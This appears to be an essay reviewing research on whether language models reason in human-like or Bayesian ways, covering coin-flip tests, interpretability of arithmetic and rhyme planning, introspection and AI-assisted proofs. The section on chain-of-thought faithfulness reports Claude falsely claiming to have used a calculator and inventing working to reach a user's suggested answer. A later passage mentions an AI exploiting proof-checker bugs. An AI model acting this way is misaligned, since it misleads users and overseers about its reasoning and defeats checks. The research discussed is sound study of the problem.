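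Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's average prediction stays the same as it generates further data. It should, because you can't learn about a coin by imagining more flips. After two heads, the probability of a third is 0.81. If you imagine that the third flip is heads, the probability of heads on the fourth rises to 0.84, and if you imagine tails, it falls to 0.66. Weighted by how likely each imagined flip is, these average out to 0.81 again. The test matters in practice, for instance if a drug company halfway through a trial of 100 patients asks a model to simulate the other 50. If the simulated patients shift the average prediction, the model has acted as if it had new evidence.

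Given 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, but they failed more often when they generated 100. Almost all failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too broad. The test assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant, which is true of coin flips but not of most text. A Bayesian could fail the test by reasonably allowing for the possibility that a person made up the sequence or that the pattern will change. Small errors also accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, which is why Falck and colleagues focus on short continuations. But a drug company needs the model to treat the order of patients as irrelevant, and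 the tests are good evidence that these models did not reliably do so.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that sensitivity to order should count as a measurable deviation from Bayesian inference rather than a refutation of the claim that models perform it. They trace this sensitivity largely to the way transformers encode the position of each token. They found that the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to observed frequencies, especially when there was little data. The comparison is useful because someone who only copied frequencies would, after seeing a coin land heads twice, be certain that the next flip would be heads.

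Studies of biased coins disagree about where the remaining errors come from. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, report that models update roughly correctly but start from poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that smaller models change their predictions too little, while larger ones often become far too confident. Expecting a fair coin too strongly would explain the smaller models' errors, but not why a larger model becomes nearly certain of the next flip after seeing both heads and tails. Extended reasoning may help. In the button game that Guiomar and colleagues used, all eight setups with extended reasoning did much better when they had more evidence, while only one of the basic setups did.

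The results from small networks do not transfer directly to large language models. Researchers who build a synthetic task know its hidden states and can train a network on as many examples as they like, but ordinary text has no agreed list of hidden states. Shai and colleagues expect that a network trained on ordinary text would have to compress its beliefs about those states. Later training on human ratings also changes the target, because it does not reward accurate prediction of the next token. This may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on Falck and colleagues' coin test than the largest GPT-3 model.

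Training on prediction produces rational inference about the source of the data, which for a language model is mostly people writing. Suppose that much of the text about coins comes from people who invent flips and avoid long runs. After four heads, tails would be the better prediction of what they write next. A network trained on this text could reason perfectly about the writers and still give the wrong odds for a real coin.

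### Can geometry amount to inference?

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks, as scientists normally use them, do not reason about uncertainty at all. According to the paper, networks divide a high-dimensional space into regions and fit a simple function in each, so they interpolate between data points and "do not update explicit hypotheses".

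To illustrate this, they trained an LSTM on the movement of an oscillator driven by a regular external force. The network reproduced the training data well, but when the force changed, its predictions drifted further and further from the actual movement, even though the oscillator still obeyed the same physical law.

This failure shows that the network had not learned the law, but it is weak evidence that networks do not make inferences. The LSTM had seen only one pattern of force during training, and its inputs were its own predictions instead of new measurements. A Bayesian who had considered only that pattern and then saw no more data would have failed too. A fairer test would train a network on many forces and let it observe the oscillator after each change.

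The small transformers also show that geometry and belief are compatible. In Shai and colleagues' networks, the point in the triangle is the belief, and new evidence moves it. A student who updates a belief by moving a pin across a triangle drawn on paper is reasoning about probabilities, as long as she moves it correctly. Le Mouël and colleagues are right that such hypotheses are not explicit, since researchers had to know the ideal beliefs in advance to find them. This is a serious drawback for scientists who want to inspect a model's assumptions, but something inside the network may still play the role of a hypothesis.

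### Different limits lead to different minds

Rational analyses of people and machines can start from the same principles and reach different conclusions. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that the distinctive features of human intelligence result from limits on time, computation and communication.

People need strong expectations that let them learn from little data, because a lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience and they must learn to recognise dangers such as tigers without seeing thousands of examples. Machines can be given more data, which is often easier than building in the right expectations. GPT-3, for example, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths estimates would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud.

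Dividing a problem into parts is useful when computation is limited. Computers can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by using a huge table of solutions. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Go experts have found some machine moves alien because they served no recognisable intermediate goal. Griffiths thinks we should expect such moves from a system with enough computing power to aim directly at a small advantage many moves later.

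People also cannot copy what they know from one brain to another, so they depend on language, teaching and institutions. A company can copy a trained network in full, which removes much of the need for teaching between identical machines.

These differences are smaller for language models than for Go programs. Language models learn from text that people wrote to get around their own limits, including textbooks that divide problems into steps. A transformer can also do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is a separate reason to work through long problems in stages. If models and people both break up problems because their computation is limited, the resemblance is not due to imitation alone.

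### Errors that come from predicting text

McCoy and colleagues used Anderson's method to predict mistakes that language models would make but a person would be unlikely to make. They assumed that a language model's goal is to predict the next word, its environment is internet text, and its limits are those of a neural network. Such a system should do better when the correct answer is a common kind of text, even on tasks where how common the text is has no bearing on the answer.

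Decoding a simple cipher is one such task. In the version most common online, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of these messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also made errors on rarer versions of the cipher. It decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

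Bayes' rule explains why probable answers have an advantage:

P(answer given message) is proportional to P(message given answer) × P(answer)

For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor cannot affect the result. But suppose a model is unsure of the letters and gives the message a probability of 0.9 if the answer is the correct but odd sentence, and 0.1 if it is a familiar wrong one. If the familiar sentence is 20 times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence has the larger product.

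People do much the same when they read a smudged letter, and it usually helps them. The model's answer is still wrong by the ordinary standard for decoding a message. The mistake comes from poor skill with the cipher combined with a habit that helps in predicting text, so it is not evidence that the model reasons by a different standard.

Training on problems with checkable answers reduces these errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It was almost equally accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter task, which is rarer.

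Newer models have nearly eliminated another of these weaknesses. GPT-4 could count 30 letters correctly but miscounted 29, a number that appears less often in text. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. With so few errors, accuracy can no longer show whether common answers are still easier for these models, but the number of tokens they use might.

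### Do networks show that good decisions need no logic?

In the 1970s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot do the calculations that economists expected of them. A chess player, for example, knows all the rules but cannot work out every consequence of a move. Simon called theories that account for such limits "theories of bounded rationality."

Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, thinks that Simon was still too attached to calculation. Computers easily take billions of logical steps, while people struggle with a few dozen, so perhaps most human decisions do not come from such steps. When a network recognises a stop sign, nobody can point to a series of logical steps that justifies the answer, and Lee compares this to intuition. Networks imitate some human abilities far better than earlier programs based on symbols and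 rules did. Lee takes this as evidence that human minds also work mainly through interaction with the world rather than stepwise logic.

Neural networks show that a system can make good decisions without explicit rules of inference. This how-possibly explanation removes one reason for thinking that skilled people must be following hidden rules, but it does not show that they aren't. The small transformers also suggest that Lee's contrast is too sharp, because a system with no written rule can still update its beliefs much as Bayes' rule requires.

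Language models only partly support Lee's claim that a learner achieves more by acting and getting feedback than by observing. Lee cites AlphaGo's practice against itself, but language models acquire much of their ability from a fixed collection of text, which they cannot question or change. Their later training involves more feedback, and it has improved the kind of reasoning that Lee contrasts with intuition. Models that write out intermediate steps now solve many problems that they could not solve by answering immediately. For a system with limited computation per token, taking explicit steps can be the resource-rational choice.

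## What do the computations inside language models look like?

Researchers can examine a network's internal computations, which its answers rarely reveal. Large language models are much harder to interpret than the small transformers that track beliefs about hidden states, but researchers have traced parts of how some large models add numbers, recall facts, write rhymes and apply rules of logic.

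A model that uses an unfamiliar procedure for a task would differ from people at Marr's algorithmic level, but if the procedure is familiar, the model would be a candidate explanation of how people do the same task.

### How researchers find and test a feature

A single unit is usually a poor guide to what a language model represents, because the same unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that can involve many units. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a pattern as a feature only if it predicts when a concept is present and changing it affects the associated behaviour.

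In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate many of Claude's units using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labeled each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. For a given prompt, they then worked out how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word.

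When the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". This suggests that Claude hadn't just memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

This was only a hypothesis about Claude, because it came from the network that imitates Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been only a by-product, we would have no reason to expect this replacement to produce the capital of California.

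Claude also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". It seems to have worked out the answer and recalled it at the same time, as a geography teacher might.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The method taught in school for 36 + 59 goes from right to left. You add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On one path, features that respond to numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

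The second path works like an entry in an addition table that many people have memorised. Unlike someone using the familiar method of addition, Claude doesn't carry, because its estimate already covers the whole sum and only has to be accurate enough to pick out the right number ending in 5.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as we would expect if the feature adds the last digits, since 9 + 9 = 18.

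The researchers also asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the computation in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

### How Llama puts numbers on circles

Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, can usually say which month comes six months after August. Earlier studies had found that language models represent the months in order around a circle, like the hours on a clock. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places around this circle.

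The model does the addition on a different set of circles, which Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains in terms of remainders. On a circle with a period of 10, numbers that differ by 10 share a position, as 4, 14 and 24 do. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Each step on this circle is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of both 4 and 14.

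| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of 6 + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit. They show that the sum ends in 4, but it could be 4, 14, 24 or 94. Circles with longer periods narrow this down. On a circle with a period of 20, the number 14 has a different position from 4 and 24, but the same position as 34. On a circle with a period of 100, every number from 0 to 99 has its own position.

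The small circles are still useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest one, which makes 14 easy to confuse with 13 or 15. A circle with a period of 2 puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two units that work with this circle, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers, such as an odd number when the answer was even. Llama resembles Claude in that part of the model determines roughly how large the sum is and another part determines the exact last digit.

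Llama uses the same module for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. The researchers identified 28 units that perform most of this computation, about 0.2% of the comparable units in their layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others instead reduced it only to 86%.

Feucht and colleagues also transplanted activity between tasks. When they inserted the part that represents the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". Moving activity from the question about August into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. When they transplanted activity from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the addition prompt still produced the right sum 63% of the time. For example, Llama might name the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October, even though its internal sum was correctly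 30. In such cases, Llama had evidently added correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month, a mistake that someone counting through the calendar month by month would not make.

The transplants sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. All the circles the researchers found have periods that divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each circle.

It is better established that Llama adds 8 and 6 than that the circles are all it uses to do so. To change Llama's answers by moving the positions directly, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later stages of the computation, and Goodfire calls the account incomplete. Enlarging the circles this much might also change the answers through a process that Llama doesn't normally use. The transplants that support the addition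 avoid this problem because they used activity at its natural strength. How Llama turns 14 into February is still unknown.

People can inspect every step of Llama's arithmetic on circles, though it seems a strange way to think. Mathematicians have long used remainders and angles this way, so Llama's method is not an example of the incommensurable abstractions that Fazi describes.

### Planning a rhyme and applying a rule

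Some computations look much more familiar. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise until the last word of the line and then pick one that fitted.

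Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made it write a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, lines ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it, since the "rabbit" features made Claude more likely to write "like", which set up a comparison to a rabbit. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems.

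Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activity at the end of lines rhyming with "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and added one and a half times the difference at the end of a new line. This was a much smaller change than the one Llama's circles needed. In all but the weakest models, steered lines had the intended rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly.

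Maar's team also tested whether the words in the middle of a line led towards the rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to complete what was left. All the models chose words that rhymed with the deleted line more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading towards a rhyme. A similar effect appeared in answers to ordinary questions. When a model was pushed from "eye" towards "heart", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before it had named either.

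People also plan some of their words before they say them, but models and people may not plan in the same way. When one of Google's Gemma models planned a rhyme, much of the information about the rhyme passed through just two attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. Different heads mattered for answering questions, so the model doesn't seem to have one general mechanism for planning.

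Experiments with logic puzzles also show orderly computation. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models problems like this one: A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B". Is C true? The answer is yes, because B is false. The researchers erased the information from each part of the problem at different layers to see where the model needed it. The facts about A and B mattered most in early layers, the definition of C in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the definition came before the facts.

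Some attention heads marked the boundaries between clauses, others gathered information at the end of each clause, and others attended from the question back to the words "true" and "false". On harder problems, the models still relied on the original facts in late layers.

This study shows when the models use each piece of information, but not how they combine the pieces. Chen and colleagues don't know what the units between the attention heads compute, and the step from "B is false" to "C is true" may well happen there. They also analysed only pairs of problems that a model got right both before and after one fact changed. In the main version of the task, the two Qwen models got both right for about 75% of pairs, but Llama did so for only 38% and Mistral for 35%. Someone tossing a coin would get both right 25% of the time, so many of the correct answers from Llama and Mistral may have been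 lucky.

### Does a chain of thought describe the real computation?

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation that produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful examples in Claude. In one faithful example, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and its internal features showed that it had used this step.

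Claude could not calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly. In one response it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, but they acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

In another case, Claude had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, but the true value is closer to 0.76. The researchers could see from Claude's features that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its steps to reach the new one. But when they suggested different answers to the square root problem, Claude still found that the square root of 64 is 8.

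With the cosine, Claude behaved like a pupil who looks up the answer at the back of the book and invents the working. Maar and colleagues cite similar results from 2023 and 2025, in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote explanations to justify it. Maar and colleagues regard this as a form of planning, since the model must already represent the suggested answer when it starts to write the steps.

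For the modelling claim, this means a chain of thought that reads like human reasoning is weak evidence that the model reasons like a person. The same model can write down the steps it used on one problem and rationalise its answer to the next, with no obvious change in style. A simple way to tell the two apart is to change the suggested answer, because steps that really support a conclusion shouldn't depend on which answer was suggested.

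### People misreport their reasons too

Claude's false description of how it adds may not be a lie. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums without writing out the steps. If so, its explanation need not match its method. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers some evidence that doing a task and explaining how it is done are separate skills. The models in that study learned to make decisions long before they could accurately describe how they made them, and the ability to describe this then appeared quite suddenly.

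People have a similar problem. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they saw a slide warning of an electric shock, but not when they saw a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless. The usual explanation is that they had inferred from the steady heartbeat that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when they were asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of this inference.

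In another experiment, people wrote essays arguing against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view in the essay. They reported that they had held their new opinion all along, even though the experimenters had recorded the old one a week earlier.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by asking what would plausibly have caused them, instead of observing the process. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. This account fits Claude's answer about 36 + 59 well, since carrying the 1 is the most plausible way to add two numbers. Unlike a person, however, Claude applies a theory about how people think to a system that works differently.

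Some researchers dispute this pessimistic view of human self-knowledge. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that *Telling More Than We Can Know* was constantly cited but that no active research programme continued its work. In that paper's most famous experiment, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this case as evidence that introspection is untrustworthy have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might, for instance, know that a pair seemed better to her without knowing that its position made it seem so.

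*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes human experiments suggesting that people report on their decisions by combining what they can observe of their own thinking with guesswork. Misleading feedback distorted their reports more when their internal evidence was weak. Most of this research concerns quick judgements. People who add on paper can usually report correctly that they carried the 1, because they attended to each step. Claude gave its answer in one word, so it is closer to someone making a quick judgement.

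Language models might also have some access to their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a self-report counts as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, isn't just inferred from what the model has already written, and describes a state the model had already registered internally. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examine experiments in which Claude models could sometimes tell that researchers had inserted a concept into their activity. Their study, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, adds a condition in which only the prompt's wording pushes the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported this as tampering too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without observing their own states.

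*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of introspection. It identifies components inside a model that affect whether the model reports an intervention and where in the text it says the intervention happened. These reports depend on something internal, but Singh and colleagues would require more than that for introspection. An alarm that goes off whenever activity passes a threshold also depends on an internal state, but nobody would say that it introspects.

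The mismatch between Claude's method and its explanation therefore gives little support to the strong form of the distinctness claim. It shows that Claude's reports about its own procedures are unreliable, as people's often are. The evidence that Claude adds in an unfamiliar way comes from the interventions, and it would be just as strong if Claude had described its method correctly or not at all.

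### How far can researchers trust these explanations?

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small part of what the model was doing. Their method doesn't explain the movement of information between words. According to Anthropic, it took them a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words. A modern chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

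The published examples are therefore a biased sample. Most come from short tasks in small models, and much more capable models now exist. Barez and colleagues note that most research looks for concepts that people readily understand. So the familiar look of Claude's route from Dallas to Austin is weak evidence about the three quarters of prompts for which researchers found no explanation.

Worse, some methods can find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for networks with random weights, which have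 learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in such networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe used the activity of a random network to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The words of a review affect that activity even in an untrained network, so a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

Interventions offer some protection, but they can also mislead, because a network may have several routes to the same answer, each sufficient on its own. Researchers can then find incompatible explanations that all pass their tests. Claude, for example, gets from Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas. A researcher who found only the direct route would conclude that Claude had memorised the answer, and one who found only the route through Texas would conclude that it had worked the answer out.

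*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and believing only results that the copy doesn't reproduce. The search that Feucht and colleagues used to locate Llama's sums belongs to a family of methods that can produce explanations even for random networks. Their conclusion is still fairly secure, because they located the sums separately for each task and then predicted what would happen when they moved activity from one task to another. We wouldn't expect an accidental pattern in questions about months to make an addition prompt produce 14.

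Even a perfect account of how Claude adds would not show that it adds differently from people. Lindsey and colleagues compare Claude with the standard methods that people learn, but people may use other methods when they add in their heads. To add 36 and 59, one person might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1. Another might estimate the total and then work out the last digit, much as Claude does. No one can record every cell in a person's brain while she adds, so researchers have to infer her method from less direct evidence, such as how long she takes and what mistakes she makes.

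Mistakes could help show whether Claude adds the way people do. A pupil who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85 instead of 95. Someone who combines an estimate with an exact last digit will also get 85 if the estimate is too low, but will get 105 if it is too high. If people adding quickly in their heads made errors of ten in both directions, and models did too, that would suggest that Claude's method is closer to human arithmetic than it seems when compared with the textbook method.

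## Do machine discoveries come from unfamiliar reasoning?

If neural networks have their own form of rationality, it should be easier to find in areas where they have surpassed people than in tasks people can already do, such as adding numbers and writing rhymes, even if networks do those tasks by an unusual method. Networks surpassed people in chess years ago, and in much of mathematics in 2026.

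### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Its neural network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for concepts missing from human games and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

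They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something that the other lacked. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, that met this condition at every move:

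v · (activity on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activity on the worse line)

The dot means multiplying each number in v by the matching unit's activation and adding the results. So v stands for something the chosen plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

Many of these candidates were useless, for example because they applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions accounted for it better than its activity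 on the human positions did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried more puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, as the first step in regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

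Four players is a small sample, and practice with this kind of puzzle may account for some of the gain. The selection also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so we can infer little from the grandmasters' success about the candidates that the weaker network failed to learn. Grandmasters may also already know a plan that is missing from human games but seldom get to play it. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a network can learn something that is new to experts and that they can learn too.

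Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual principles. They suggest that people learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. If so, AlphaZero differs from grandmasters in its concepts and in which ideas it gives weight to. Its standard of good play, like AlphaGo Zero's, is still the human one of winning.

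### Two proofs from November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each number x above 2 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,630 primes below one million. The actual number is 78,498, a gap of about 132. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for one million.

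On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude models to prove the hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 200 days.

There is no paper to read instead of the code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge called his attempt at a written version an "unreadable travesty of slop". The day after the announcement, the Lean community certified that the code proves the classical hypothesis.

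The proof was partly human work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Its components are therefore familiar, though the way it combines them could still be strange.

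A startup called Physical Superintelligence had announced a very different proof earlier that month, also found with an internal Claude model. It settles a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if the output of a low-degree polynomial varies appreciably, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. If you average 1,000 inputs, for example, no single input has much influence, and the output stays close to 0.5 for nearly every random choice of inputs. The proof shows that when the output does vary appreciably, the influence of some input is at least roughly 1/d⁶, where d is the degree.

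Experts have understood this proof, and four of them have written an exposition for other mathematicians. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admits that he has not yet understood it. He believes it because those experts do and because Lean has checked it. He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some years.

### Length, strangeness and validity

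The Riemann proof is too long for anyone to read, but length alone doesn't make its reasoning alien. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by hand would take thousands of years, even though the method is familiar to ten-year-olds.

A short argument, on the other hand, can use unfamiliar reasoning. Most children asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 do it one by one. A child who notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101 gets the answer, 50 × 101 = 5,050, almost at once. Her classmates may not have thought of this, but they can see that it works.

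Reasoners with different standards of validity disagree about what counts as a proof. For example, the 1/ln(x) rule predicts too many primes for every limit that anyone has computed. A reasoner who took those cases as proof that the rule always predicts too many would be using a standard that mathematicians reject. That conclusion would also be false, since J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the rule eventually predicts too few.

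Only a different standard of reasoning would support the strong form of the distinctness claim, and the length of the Riemann proof is not evidence of one. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, which people wrote and can read. A person with enough time could check any line of the proof by the same rules.

### The four-colour precedent

Long before language models, mathematicians were arguing about proofs that no one could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that each arrangement was impossible in such a map, which was far too much work to check by hand.

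The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result as a theorem meant changing the concept of proof, because mathematicians had always been able to survey their proofs. He imagined a Martian, Simon, who is so brilliant that other Martian mathematicians start to accept a result merely because "Simon says" it is true. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

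Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. If so, a new way of checking proofs does not change the standard for being a proof. This seems right, just as accountants did not change what it means for the books to balance when they replaced ledgers with spreadsheets.

Claude resembles Simon, but nobody has to trust Claude about the Riemann hypothesis. Simon both found his results and vouched for them, while Lean is a separate program that would reject a bad step whether it came from Claude, Alpöge or anyone or anything else. Similarly, in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole proof of the four-colour theorem with a general-purpose proof checker, so mathematicians no longer had to trust a program written for that one problem.

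People who rely on a formal proof still have to trust the checker. Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's core have let through proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such faults. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed about proofs of this kind: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it depends on a bug. The Lean community checked all four. Human readers also miss errors. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. Aaronson notes that several AI results without Lean certificates have been retracted so far, but none with certificates have been.

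The Riemann proof fails one human standard, which is that mathematics should give people understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not just theorems. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that people understand a result when they have grasped its central idea well enough to work out the rest themselves. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years distilling the Riemann proof until it meets this test.
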